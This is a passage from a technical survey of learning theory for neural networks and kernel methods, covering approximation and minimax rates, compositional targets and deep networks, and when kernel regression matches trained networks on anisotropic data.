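The same estimator works for every row, and the relevant directions don't have to be specified in advance, but it needs a suitable δ, which differs from row to row. If the target is linear, the bound is of the same order as for a method that fits only linear functions. The rows assume that G is a constant, as it is for the logistic loss. For the squared loss, G grows with δ, so the bounds get worse in the rows where δ has to grow with n.

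The bound for s directions is still far from practical. With d = 100 and s = 2, it equals 10·n^(−1/5), which drops below 0.1 only after 10 billion examples. The number of examples needed for a fixed error grows like d^((s+3)/2), which is d² for a Lipschitz function of one projection. It grows only like d when the target is a single neuron, whereas the kernels of Ghorbani and colleagues don't reach a small error when the number of examples grows like any fixed power of d, unless σ is a polynomial.

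Replacing the ReLU with a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 improves some of the rates. Any Lipschitz function of one projection is a mixture of steps with finite total weight, so it belongs to the corresponding F1. The n^(−1/4) in the fourth row then becomes n^(−1/2), though with a worse dependence on d.

### More inputs than examples

When the target depends on a few coordinates rather than a few arbitrary directions, the factor √d can shrink to a logarithm. Bach gets this by fixing the ℓ1 norm of each neuron's weights (the sum of their absolute values) instead of their Euclidean length.

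The choice of norm affects the last step of the complexity calculation. The largest inner product of the random walk with a vector of fixed length is proportional to the walk's distance from its start. With a vector of fixed ℓ1 norm, it is proportional to the walk's largest coordinate in absolute value. If every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1, each coordinate of the walk is about √n in size after n steps. The distance over all d coordinates is then about √(dn), but the largest coordinate is only about √(2n log d).

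The ℓ1 norm penalizes neurons that use many inputs. A weight vector of Euclidean length 1 with q non-zero entries has an ℓ1 norm of at most √q, so the bound has a factor of √q instead of √d. For a Lipschitz function of q unknown coordinates, the bound is √q·((log d)/n)^(1/(q+3)), up to a factor of log n. The bound holds even when d is much larger than n, and the inputs may be correlated in any way. The gain disappears if the direction uses nearly all the inputs, because √q is then about as large as √d.

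Take the product of three signs again. It depends on the inputs only through the sum t = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, so it is also a single-index model. When t is −3, −1, 1 or 3, the product is −1, 1, −1 or 1, and so is the output of the network

(t + 3)₊ − (1)₊ − 2(t + 1)₊ + 2(t − 1)₊.

Under the new convention, each neuron adds to the network's total weight the size of its output weight times the sum of the absolute values of its input weights and constant. The total is 6 + 1 + 8 + 8 = 23, so γ₁ is at most 23 regardless of the number of inputs. For a product of k signs, the same construction gives a norm that grows like k².

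Bach's bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss is 4Gδ√(2 log(d+1))/√n. With δ = 23, G = 1 and d = 1000, it guarantees an excess loss below 0.1 after about 47 million examples. That is far more than the 40 examples that exhaustive search needs, and not much less than the 150 million that a linear method needs for a squared error of 0.1. But the bound's loose constants matter less as d grows. Increasing d from 1000 to a million only doubles the number of examples Bach's bound requires, while it multiplies the number for linear methods by a billion.

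### Matching lower bounds

Bach's rates are all upper bounds, so they don't rule out a better method or show that F2 does as badly as its own bounds allow. But the exponent for s directions is close to the best possible. By the classical rate for smooth functions, someone who already knew the s directions could get a typical error of n^(−1/(s+2)), compared with Bach's n^(−1/(s+3)).

Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, found the minimax rate for F1 as a whole, up to logarithms. They define a space through the second derivatives of a function along every direction, and prove that it is the same as F1 for the ReLU, with an equivalent norm. The space contains functions that are very smooth in all directions as well as much rougher functions that vary in only one. The *minimax rate* is the best worst-case squared error that any estimator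 can achieve on functions whose norm is below a fixed bound, and here it is n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)). They also prove that the worst-case error of estimators that are linear in the labels shrinks no faster than n^(−3/(d+3)).

| Number of inputs d | Data needed to halve the error, best estimator | Data needed to halve the lower bound for linear estimators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 | 3.4 times | 20 times |
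| 100 | 3.9 times | 20 billion times |

With one input, the gap is too small to matter much. With 100 inputs, the minimax exponent is 0.507, so Bach's n^(−1/2) was already almost optimal for targets inside F1. Both of Parhi and Nowak's results hold d fixed, and their constants depend on d in unspecified ways, so the table shows how fast the error falls but not how large it is.

They also fitted functions of two inputs. A thin-plate spline, which is a kernel method, fitted a smooth sum of three Gaussian bumps about as well as a ReLU network did. The network also fitted a triangular wave running in a random direction well, but the spline did not. They chose each method's penalty strength by hand and judged the results by eye, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't measure the gap between the methods.

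*Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU^k neural networks* (2023) shows that the minimax rate follows from the size of the class of functions with γ₁ ≤ 1. The logarithm of the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover this class is of order ε^(−2d/(d+3)). Roughly, n noisy examples are enough to distinguish functions at distance ε once nε² exceeds this logarithm. Setting the two equal gives the rate ε² = n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)).

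Parhi and Nowak's estimator is closer to common practice than Bach's definition suggests. Practitioners often train with weight decay, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. For one ReLU neuron with output weight a and inner weights w, the penalty is proportional to (a² + ‖w‖²)/2, and the neuron's threshold isn't penalized. Multiplying w and the threshold by a positive number and dividing a by the same number doesn't change the network's output, so at a minimum the two terms must be equal, and the penalty is proportional to |a|‖w‖. The sum of these penalties over the neurons is essentially the variation norm. A sufficiently wide network trained with weight decay therefore achieves the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors, if training reaches the global minimum.

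The ℓ1 version took longer to settle. Li, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces*, penalise the sum over neurons of |a| times the ℓ1 norm of the inner weights and threshold. For a finite network, this sum is Bach's total weight. For the ReLU, they get the same rate as Parhi and Nowak, up to a logarithm, and extend it to powers of the ReLU. They also study spaces between F2 and F1, which use the integral of |p| raised to a power between 1 and 2 instead of the integral of |p| or p².

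The gap between linear and nonlinear methods also appears in related function spaces. *Best m-term trigonometric approximation in weighted Wiener spaces and applications* (2025) studies a class defined by the sizes of Fourier coefficients. Nonlinear methods can recover these functions from m function values with an error about m^(1/2) times smaller than that of any linear method, up to logarithms. For spaces modelled on Barron's, *Nonlocal techniques for the analysis of deep ReLU neural network approximations* (2025) finds that a number of samples proportional to d is enough.

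The minimax rate for Barron's own classes was the last to be established. Ma and Yang (2026), in *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, study functions for which the integral of (1 + ‖ω‖)^β |f̂(ω)| is bounded. Barron's condition is the case β = 1. The best possible squared error is n^(−(d+2β)/(2d+2β)) up to logarithmic factors, and a least-squares fit over suitably sized deep ReLU networks achieves it. For β = 1 and d = 100, this rate is about n^(−0.505), compared with n^(−0.5) in Barron's bound from the 1990s.

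## What do deep networks gain on functions built from simple parts?

Two-layer networks can avoid the curse of dimensionality when the target depends on only a few directions, but many functions with a simple structure depend on every direction. One example is the pairwise function of 1,024 inputs, which combines its inputs two at a time over ten rounds. If we know only that it has two bounded derivatives, the best possible rate is n^(−4/1028), so a million examples cut the error by about 5 percent. Schmidt-Hieber proved that a deep network fitted to the data can reach a rate close to n^(−2/3), as if the function had only two inputs.

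### The composition class

Schmidt-Hieber writes the target as a chain f₀ = g_q ∘ … ∘ g₁ ∘ g₀, with g₀ applied first. Stage i can have many outputs, but each depends on at most t_i variables and has smoothness β_i. Smoothness β below 1 means that moving the input by a small distance δ changes the output by at most a constant times δ^β, so the square root has smoothness 1/2. The pairwise function has ten stages with t_i = 2.

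An error at one stage passes through all the later ones. A later function with bounded slope multiplies the error by at most a constant, but a rougher function can do more damage. The square root, for example, can turn an error of 0.0001 into one of 0.01. The *effective smoothness* of stage i accounts for this:

β_i* = β_i · min(β_{i+1}, 1) · … · min(β_q, 1).

The classical rate for a function of t_i variables with this smoothness is n^(−2β_i*/(2β_i*+t_i)). The slowest stage determines the rate for the whole chain:

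φ_n = max over i of n^(−2β_i*/(2β_i*+t_i)).

A stage with many variables does not slow the rate if it is smooth enough. In the additive model f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), the last stage has d variables, but it only adds them, and a sum has derivatives of every order. We can therefore treat the last stage as being as smooth as we like, so φ_n is n^(−2β/(2β+1)), the rate for a single variable, where β is the smoothness of the functions f_j. The same function can often be written as a chain in several ways, and the fastest of the resulting rates applies.

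### The theorem and its conditions

The networks in the theorem have ReLU activations, L hidden layers and at most s non-zero weights, all between −1 and 1. Their outputs stay below a constant F, which must be at least as large as the bound on the target's components. The other conditions link the size of the network to the number of examples:

- The depth L is at least a certain multiple of log n and at most of order nφ_n.
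- Every hidden layer has at least on the order of nφ_n neurons.
- The number s of non-zero weights is of order nφ_n log n.

Under these conditions, the empirical risk minimiser has an error of at most C φ_n L log² n, which becomes C φ_n log³ n when L is of order log n. The constant C depends on d and the structure of the target, but not on n. Since the widths have no upper limit, the network can have far more weights than examples, as long as most of the weights are zero.

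The original depth condition requires about 600 layers for the pairwise function with smoothness 2 and a million examples. Schmidt-Hieber and Vu (2023), in a *Correction* to the paper, multiplied the contribution of each stage by (β_i + t_i)/(2β_i* + t_i), which lowers the requirement to about 400 layers in this case but raises it when the later stages are very rough.

No estimator can improve much on φ_n in the worst case. Schmidt-Hieber proves this for inputs whose density lies between two positive constants, provided that every stage before a component has at least as many inputs as that component has variables. He puts an unknown pattern of small bumps in the slowest stage. The earlier stages copy their inputs, and the later ones apply a power such as the square root. Finding the bumps is as hard as ordinary regression with t_i variables and smoothness β_i*.

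### Why the proof works

Depth makes multiplication cheap. Let T be the tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the second half. A few ReLU neurons can compute it. Applying T repeatedly gives zigzags with more and more teeth, and

x² ≈ x − T(x)/4 − T(T(x))/16 − T(T(T(x)))/64 − …

With k applications of T, the error is at most 4^(−(k+1)), so ten applications bring it down to at most about 2 × 10^(−7). A two-layer network needs more than 700 neurons for the same accuracy. Deep networks can then use squares to approximate products, because xy = ((x+y)² − x² − y²)/2.

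Since networks can multiply, they can compute polynomials. Schmidt-Hieber divides the domain of each component into N cubes and builds a subnetwork that approximates the component by a Taylor polynomial on each cube. If the component has smoothness β and depends on t variables, the error is of order N^(−β/t), and the subnetwork has on the order of N log n non-zero weights. He places the subnetworks for one stage side by side and feeds their outputs into the next stage. If some are shallower, extra layers can carry their outputs forward, because the ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged.

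The error from fitting noise depends on the number of non-zero weights, s. If we round each of these weights to a fine grid, the class shrinks to a finite list of networks. The logarithm of the list's length, including the choice of which weights are non-zero, is of order sL log n. As with any finite list of candidates, the error from fitting noise is roughly this logarithm divided by n, which is about NL(log² n)/n when s is of order N log n. The squared approximation error is N^(−2β*/t), where β* is the effective smoothness. Ignoring L and the logarithms, the two errors are equal when N = n^(t/(2β*+t)), and both are then φ_n.

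### The optimisation gap

The theorem also covers procedures that return a network from the class without minimising the training error. Schmidt-Hieber defines the *optimisation gap* Δ_n as the expected difference between the returned network's training error and the lowest training error in the class. The gap is zero for the empirical risk minimiser. The procedure's prediction error is at most of order φ_n L log² n + Δ_n. If Δ_n is larger than a constant times φ_n L log² n, the prediction error is also at least a constant times Δ_n.

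The upper bound is expected, since a procedure that fits badly may predict badly. The lower bound holds because networks with so few non-zero weights can't memorise noise, so even the best network in the class has a training error close to the noise variance. Training and test error nearly agree across the class, so a network whose training error is Δ_n higher than the best network's also does about that much worse on new examples.

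This reasoning fails for a dense network that fits every label exactly. Its training error is as small as possible, but its predictions between the data points can be good or bad. Schmidt-Hieber acknowledges that Δ_n alone doesn't determine the prediction error in that case.

He doesn't bound Δ_n for stochastic gradient descent. He only mentions a heuristic, based on models of disordered magnets, by which the training errors of all local minima would lie in a band just above the global minimum. A proof of this would bound Δ_n for every method that reaches a local minimum.

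### Wavelets on a function of a sum

Schmidt-Hieber compares networks with wavelet series on targets of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h has smoothness α ≤ 1 and the inputs are uniform on the unit cube. A wavelet series estimator uses a fixed set of wavelets and estimates each one's coefficient by averaging the label times the wavelet over the n samples. Each estimated coefficient has a variance of at least 1/n, and each omitted coefficient adds its squared true value to the error. The total error is therefore at least the sum, over all wavelets, of the smaller of 1/n and the squared coefficient.

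To make this sum large, he constructs a function h for each level of resolution j. At level j there are on the order of 2^(jd) wavelets whose squared coefficients are all about 2^(−j(2α+d)). If we choose j so that this value equals 1/n, then 2^j = n^(1/(2α+d)), and the sum is about

2^(jd)/n = n^(d/(2α+d))/n = n^(−2α/(2α+d)).

The bound holds for every fixed choice of which wavelets to keep, even one that uses knowledge of the target. Empirical risk minimisation over sparse deep networks has an error of at most a constant times n^(−2α/(2α+1)) log³ n. Hayakawa and Suzuki's convex-hull argument also explains this gap.

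With α = 1, d = 10 and a million examples, the power-of-n factor is 0.0001 in the network's bound and 0.1 in the wavelet bound. But the network's bound also has a factor of log³ n, which is about 2,600, so it is 0.26 before we include its constant. If both constants were 1, the network's bound would fall below the wavelet bound at around 25 million examples. The logarithms are probably an artifact of the proof, as Schmidt-Hieber says. *Estimation of a function of low local dimensionality by deep neural networks* (Kohler, Krzyżak and Langer, 2020) cites work that removes them in some cases.

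The wavelet comparison provides no evidence about the benefit of depth. Its target varies only along the direction (1, …, 1), so Bach's two-layer estimator also avoids an exponent that worsens with d.

### Do the networks have to be sparse?

The *Annals of Statistics* published Schmidt-Hieber's paper in 2020 with four comments and a reply. In one comment, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) doubted that sparsity describes the networks people use. Their example was VGG-19, an image classifier with about 143 million weights, trained on 1.2 million images. The theorem requires fewer non-zero weights than examples. But when they plotted the trained weights of the fully connected layers, which contain 123 million of the weights, they found a nearly Gaussian distribution and no sign of sparsity.

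In *Rejoinder*, Schmidt-Hieber (2020) replied that pruning can remove about 90 percent of the weights in fully connected layers without loss. Pruning VGG-19 this way would still leave about 12 million weights, ten times the number of images.

Kohler and Langer (2019) proved in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression* that the rate doesn't require sparse networks. They assume that every component has smoothness at least 1 and allow components in the same stage to differ in smoothness and number of variables. The least-squares fit over fully connected networks then has an error of order φ_n log⁶ n. In one version of the theorem, the depth is of order log n and the width is of order n^(t/(2(2β+t))), with t and β taken from the slowest stage. Two adjacent layers of this width have about n^(t/(2β+t)) connections between them, which equals nφ_n. So, up to logarithmic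 factors, these networks have as many weights in total as Schmidt-Hieber's networks have non-zero weights.

The other version has constant width and a depth that grows like a power of n. In his rejoinder, Schmidt-Hieber objected that such networks are unlike those used in practice. He added that for these networks to approximate functions as efficiently as possible, their weights must change discontinuously as the target changes, which might make training unstable.

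Fully connected networks are easier to set up because Kohler and Langer's theorem specifies the whole architecture, whereas Schmidt-Hieber's specifies how many weights are non-zero but not which ones. Kohler and Langer did not try to reduce the constants, which are still too large to be practical. For one component with two variables and smoothness 2, their construction uses at least 6,144 · n^(1/6) neurons per layer, or about 61,000 for a million examples.

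Sparse networks can still have an advantage over fully connected ones. Kohler, Krzyżak and Langer studied functions that depend on a few inputs in each region of the input space, with different inputs in different regions. They suspected that bike rentals in Washington have this structure, because the weather may hardly matter during rush hour on working days but matter a lot at weekends. They proved that sparse networks converge at a rate set by the number of inputs that matter locally. Sparse networks also did better than fully connected ones in simulations and on real data.

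Ghorbani and colleagues mention the popular idea that stochastic gradient descent keeps a dense network simple without any constraint on its weights. Schmidt-Hieber doubts that this is enough when the labels are noisy. In a simplified one-input network with fixed inner weights, gradient descent from zero converges to the solution with the smallest weights among those that fit every label. He shows that this solution is close to a cubic spline through the data points. Wherever several neighboring labels lie above the true function, the spline does too. This happens on a constant fraction of the input range however large n is, so the error doesn't go to zero. He conjectures that deep networks behave the same way.

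### Dimension and computation

Ghorbani and colleagues also pointed out that a rate without d in the exponent can still depend on d elsewhere. Schmidt-Hieber's proof treats the sum in an additive model as a very smooth function of d variables, and approximating such a function works only when n is much larger than d^d, which is 10 billion examples for ten inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues suggested adding the terms in pairs over log₂ d rounds, so that no component has more than two variables. In his reply, Schmidt-Hieber instead built a separate network for each term and added up their outputs, which gives a bound of order d · n^(−2β/(2β+1)) log³ n. This settles the objection for additive models, but the constants for general compositions can still grow quickly with d.

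Ghorbani and colleagues' last objection was about computation. They generated data with 500 input variables from two functions of a single direction, φ₁(⟨θ, x⟩) and φ₂(⟨θ, x⟩). φ₁ is a rescaled tanh, and φ₂ is a combination of tanh, tanh³ and tanh⁵ with no component of degree four or less under the Gaussian distribution. Both are very smooth, so by their reading of the theorem the error for both should be about (log n)²/n, or 0.0006 for 250,000 examples, ignoring constants. They trained ReLU networks with one, two or three hidden layers of 100 neurons by stochastic gradient descent. The networks learned φ₁ from relatively little data but had difficulty with φ₂ at every depth, even with 250,000 examples.

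Schmidt-Hieber replied that the theorem applies to any estimator and that Δ_n contains the effect of the algorithm. This is correct, but the difficulty then lies in estimating Δ_n, as he concedes. He also cited simulations with Konstantin Eckle in which deep networks came close to the theoretical bounds. These required careful initialisation, and sometimes a restart when training got stuck in a poor local minimum. The experiment with φ₂ shows that two functions with the same φ_n can be very different to train on, which is consistent with the theorem.

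### Training on hierarchical targets

A small φ_n doesn't guarantee efficient training. The product of k signs is a tree of two-variable products, the same structure as the pairwise function, but every known algorithm for learning it from noisy examples takes time d^(ck). *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) also distinguishes between representing such functions and learning them from examples. Proofs that training succeeds therefore need further assumptions, usually that the label correlates with the outputs of the early stages.

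Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, proved the first such result for networks whose depth grows with the input dimension d. Their targets are networks with the activation σ(z) = z², so a target with L layers is a polynomial of degree 2^L. Layer l has about d^(1/2^l) features, so when d is one million, layers two, three and four have about 32, 6 and 2 features. They also assume that each layer contributes much less to the output than the one before it. To support this assumption, they report that a network with two hidden layers classifies over 75 percent of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, while going from seven layers to eight adds less than one percentage point.

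A variant of stochastic gradient descent learns these targets with time and samples polynomial in d. Kernel methods and two-layer networks with activations of degree 2^L need d to a power proportional to 2^L, even to reach an error of d^(−0.01). The result requires L to grow more slowly than log log d, so for realistic d it covers only a few layers.

Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation is that the higher layers help to correct the lower ones. Their example is the target

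x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)².

Ideally, the lower layers would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and the higher layers would build the rest from it. At first, though, the lower layers fit the best polynomial of degree four, which may include a spurious x₃ term because x₃ also affects the label through the large bracket. Once the higher layers learn the bracket, they account for that part of the label, and the x₃ term in the lower layers shrinks. Training the layers one at a time and freezing each one afterward would leave the spurious term in place.

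For other targets, training one layer at a time is enough. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, used Gaussian inputs and targets with three steps:

1. Project the input onto d^ε hidden directions, with ε between 0 and 1.
2. Apply a polynomial of degree k to each projection and add up the results with random weights, which gives a single number h.
3. Output g(h) for some function g.

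A three-layer network finds the hidden directions from about d^(1+ε) examples, learns h from about d^(kε), and learns g from a small number more. Learning h takes fewer examples because the network has reduced the d inputs to d^ε, so a polynomial of degree k takes (d^ε)^k examples instead of d^k. For g = tanh, k = 3 and ε = 1/2, the network needs about d^1.5 examples in total, or 32,000 for d = 1000, ignoring logarithms and constants. A kernel method needs about d², or a million, to learn just the quadratic part of the same target. Two-layer networks fall in between, because they can find the hidden directions but have no second hidden layer to compute h.

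Earlier proofs for three-layer networks kept the first layer fixed. For functions of a single quadratic form, the first ones required about d⁴ examples, and later ones about d². Dandi and colleagues' full proof covers only three-layer networks whose layers are trained separately, but in their simulations, networks behaved similarly when all layers were trained at once, as is usual. In February 2026, *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* still called a rigorous account of the computational advantage of depth a central open problem.

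Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, studied networks with more than three layers. In a random hierarchy model, the label is a symbol at the root of a tree. Each symbol produces a group of s symbols at the level below, by one of m equally likely rules, and the s^L symbols after L levels are the input. For s = 2 and L = 10, the input has 1,024 symbols. Ren and colleagues assume that no group can come from two different symbols, and prove that gradient descent, applied to one layer at a time, trains an L-layer convolutional network to predict the label from about m^L examples. For m = 2 and L = 10, this is on the order of a thousand examples, ignoring lower-order factors in the bound.

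The network is never given the intermediate symbols, but it can recover what it needs about them from the labels. Suppose two groups at the bottom level come from the same parent symbol. Once we know the parent, the group gives no further information about the label, so the best prediction of the label is the same for both groups. A layer that learns to predict the label from one group therefore gives them the same output, and the next layer receives a shorter sequence. Each layer combines fixed random features with one trained weight matrix, so it is a linear method applied to the output of the layer below. In this model, feature learning comes entirely from stacking such layers.

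Ren and colleagues assume that the learner knows s, so the architecture matches the tree. They place *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) among the results in which the learner also receives the correct intermediate values. The researchers who introduced random hierarchy models conjectured that shallow networks need about m^(s^L) examples, which is 2^1024 in the example above, but that half of the conjecture remains unproved.

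## When do kernel methods catch up?

Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images with d = 784 pixels each, has more than d training examples but fewer than d². If the images were spread evenly over a sphere, a rotation-invariant kernel would learn only the linear part of the target from this much data. But when Ghorbani and colleagues fitted several models to these images, kernel ridge regression was about as accurate as a trained two-layer network, and only the linear model was less accurate.

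Kernels also come close on photographs if they copy the structure of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image. *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (Shankar, Fang and colleagues, 2020) compared such kernels with networks of the same architecture. Both reached 99.5 percent accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a ten-layer kernel reached 88.2 percent and the matching network 91.2 percent. An ordinary Gaussian kernel, which is rotation-invariant, reached 57.4 percent.

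### Inputs that vary most in the relevant directions

In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, Ghorbani and colleagues explain the puzzle with the *spiked covariates model* ("covariates" means inputs). The label depends on only d₀ of the d directions, called the signal directions, and the inputs vary more along these. The variance is r² along each signal direction and 1 along each of the others. More precisely, the signal part of the input is uniform on a sphere of radius r√d₀, and the rest is uniform on a separate sphere of radius √(d − d₀).

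The *effective dimension* of these inputs is

d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

If the number of examples lies between d_eff^l and d_eff^(l+1), with a small margin at each end, kernel ridge regression with a smooth rotation-invariant kernel learns only the part of the target of degree at most l. The kernel must give weight to every degree up to l and to at least one higher degree, and the ridge penalty must stay bounded. When r = 1, this is the earlier theorem for a single sphere. The new theorem lets d₀, r² and n grow as powers of d, so a fixed ratio such as r² = 4 doesn't change any exponent.

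A rough calculation shows where d/r² comes from. The total variance of the input is V = r²d₀ + (d − d₀). The kernel depends on two inputs only through ⟨x, x′⟩, and its degree-k term is proportional to (⟨x, x′⟩/V)^k. Expanding the power gives one feature for each product of k directions, whose weight is the product of their variances divided by V^k. For k signal directions, the weight is (r²/V)^k. Kernel ridge regression learns a feature once the number of examples times the feature's weight exceeds a constant, so it needs about (V/r²)^k examples to learn a product of k signal directions. The ratio V/r² equals d₀ + (d − d₀)/r², which is always between d_eff and 2d_eff.

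With d = 1024 and d₀ = 16, a target of degree 4 needs on the order of d_eff⁴ examples:

| Variance ratio r² | Effective dimension | Examples for degree 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1024 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 8 | 128 | 270 million |
| 64 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 512 | 16 | 65,536 |

Once r² reaches 64, the kernel does as well, up to constants, as it would if it received only the input's components along the 16 directions. Raising r² further doesn't improve its performance.

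Uneven variance helps kernel methods only if the target depends on the high-variance directions. At r² = 64 the total variance is 2,032, so by the same calculation, learning a product of four low-variance directions takes about 2,032⁴ examples, 15 times as many as when all the variances are equal.

### The best network and the trained network

Ghorbani and colleagues prove a theorem about two-layer networks with the best possible weights and unlimited data. If the number of neurons N lies between d₀^l and d₀^(l+1), some network has an error no larger than the squared norm of the part of the target above degree l + 1, up to a vanishing factor. The smallest achievable error doesn't depend on r, so in the example above, on the order of 16³ = 4,096 neurons are enough for degree 4 at every variance ratio. A network linearised at random starting weights needs on the order of 1024³ neurons, or about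 a billion, when r = 1.

The proof pairs two neurons with inner weights w + εa and w, and output weights 1/ε and −1/ε. As ε shrinks, their sum approaches ⟨a, x⟩σ′(⟨w, x⟩), which is a feature of the linearised network. A network with N neurons can therefore approximate a linearised network with N/2 neurons and any choice of inner weights. If those weights lie in the space of signal directions, the other d − d₀ directions have no effect and the problem has only d₀ dimensions. Random starting weights almost never lie close to that space.

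This doesn't show that training finds such weights. On their conference poster, Ghorbani and colleagues describe a theorem for networks trained by gradient descent as "currently out of reach". Instead, they locate the signal directions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the inputs vary most, and train a network on the inputs projected onto the signal directions. With between d₀^l and d₀^(l+1) examples, this method learns the part of the target up to degree l.

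But principal component analysis doesn't use the labels, so kernel ridge regression on the projected inputs would still count as a linear method, and it would need equally few examples. The gap in this model is therefore between networks and kernels that treat all directions alike, at least when the signal directions have enough extra variance for principal component analysis to find them. When r = 1, they have no extra variance.

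### Simulations with 16 signal directions

To study the effect of training, Ghorbani and colleagues generated data with d = 1024, d₀ = 16 and r² ranging from 1 to about 500. The target was a sum of three parts of equal size, one built from products of two signal coordinates, one from products of three and one from products of four. The best linear fit therefore explains none of the target's squared norm, the best quadratic fit explains a third, and the best cubic fit explains two thirds.

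They first trained about 10,000 models on 2²⁰ (about a million) examples each, so that the number of neurons would limit the error more than the amount of data. The trained networks had much lower error than random features or linearised networks with the same number of parameters, and their error depended much less on r.

Random features also beat linearised networks with the same number of parameters. For degree 4 at r² = 64, random features need about 16⁴ = 65,536 weights, while a linearised network needs about 16³ × 1024, or 4.2 million.

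They then varied the number of examples from 50 to 100,000 and compared a network of 4,096 neurons with kernel ridge regression using the neural tangent kernel. The kernel's error was much larger than the network's and rose quickly as r fell. This error crossed that of the best degree-l polynomial when n was roughly d_eff^l, as the theorem predicts. With equal variances, 100,000 examples is fewer than d², so the theorem predicts that the kernel learns nothing about this target.

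The network's error also rose as r fell, though more slowly. The best possible network does equally well at every r, so the cause must lie in training or in the limited data. Ghorbani and colleagues left this open, but later work shows that uneven variance can make a hidden direction easier for gradient descent to find:

- Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data*, studied single-index models whose inputs have extra variance along one direction. If that direction lines up with the hidden one and the extra variance is large enough, the sample complexity no longer depends on the *information exponent*, the lowest degree at which the label correlates with a polynomial of the hidden direction. Their networks also beat the lower bounds for rotation-invariant kernels. But a common version of gradient descent, which keeps each weight vector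 at length 1, can fail even with perfect alignment. They fix this with a different normalisation of the weights.
- Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025), in *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, proved that ordinary stochastic gradient descent on one neuron adapts to the variances without estimating them first. Their upper and lower bounds on the sample complexity depend on an effective dimension instead of d.

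### Adding noise to images

In photographs, the low frequencies, which are smooth changes over large areas, account for most of the variance. They probably also determine most of the label, since we can often recognise an object in a blurred picture. The spiked model then suggests that we can make kernels fail by evening out the variances or by removing the information from the high-variance directions.

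To even out the variances, Ghorbani and colleagues added noise to the high frequencies of the Fashion-MNIST images, in both the training and test sets. They left unchanged a low-frequency region that holds over 95 percent of the variation in the data. At the highest setting, the noise vector was three times as long as the image vector, so it made up about 90 percent of the squared length of the noisy image. The network had 4,096 neurons and the random features model had 321,126, so the two models had about the same number of trainable weights.

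As the noise grew, the kernels, random features and linearised network lost accuracy quickly, while the trained network lost less. The plotted accuracies range from about 82 to 92 percent, so the gap was at most about ten percentage points.

They repeated the experiment on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and cats, with 10,000 training images. The network's lead over the neural tangent kernel grew from 0.6 percentage points without noise (12 of the 2,000 test images) to 4.5 points at the highest noise setting (90 images). The smaller lead could easily be chance, but the larger one is hard to explain that way.

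They replaced the lowest frequencies of each image with random noise with the same mean and covariance. The inputs then vary as unevenly as before, but the directions with the most variance no longer contain information about the label. On Fashion-MNIST, they compared fully connected networks of two and three layers with the matching kernels. On CIFAR-10, they compared a five-layer convolutional network with its neural tangent kernel and replaced up to half of the frequencies. The kernels and networks had similar accuracy on the original images, but the kernels deteriorated much faster as the share of noise grew. The drop was far larger than in the high-frequency experiment, as accuracies fell from about 90 percent towards 20 percent.

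The theorem doesn't cover the CIFAR-10 comparison, because a convolutional kernel isn't rotation-invariant. Shankar and colleagues whitened their images, which evens out the variances across directions. In the spiked model, this would raise the effective dimension and hurt the kernel. But whitening raised the accuracy of their five-layer kernel from 77.7 to 85.8 percent, while the matching network improved only from 87.8 to 89.8 percent. So the spiked model is a poor guide to kernels with the structure of images built in.

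### From two variances to a whole spectrum

Real inputs have many different variances instead of two. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, extend the rule for feature weights to this case. If the input has variance γ_i along its i-th principal direction, a polynomial that has degree α_i in each direction i gets the weight

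c_k · γ₁^(α₁) · γ₂^(α₂) · … · γ_d^(α_d),

where k is the total degree and c_k depends only on the kernel and the typical length of the inputs. They prove this for Gaussian inputs in the limit where the kernel varies slowly over the range of the data. From the variances and a polynomial expansion of the target, they then predicted how the kernel's error falls with the number of examples on ImageNet and two smaller image sets, including the constants. The rule fits less well on simpler data such as MNIST and tables of measurements, which look less Gaussian.

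They also trained three-layer networks, with feature learning, on single polynomials. The time to reach an error of 0.1 was proportional to the inverse square root of the polynomial's weight. For a polynomial with 1/10,000 the weight of another, a kernel needs about 10,000 times as many examples, while a network needs 100 times the training time. This agrees with the simulations of Ghorbani and colleagues, where both methods did worse on more even inputs but the kernel's performance fell more.

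Two more papers study inputs whose i-th variance is proportional to i^(−α). *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (2025) was the first, as far as its authors know, to combine such inputs with nonlinear features. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) shows that the outcome changes at α = 1. Above 1, the effective dimension, which is the sum of the variances divided by the largest one, stays bounded as d grows. For α = 2 it is at most about 1.64. Any sample size that grows like a power of d is then effectively unlimited data, and the classical theory for fixed dimension applies. Below 1, the effective dimension keeps growing with d, but more slowly than d. For α = 1/2 and d = 1024, it is about 63.

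### Fixed kernels and trained networks on real data

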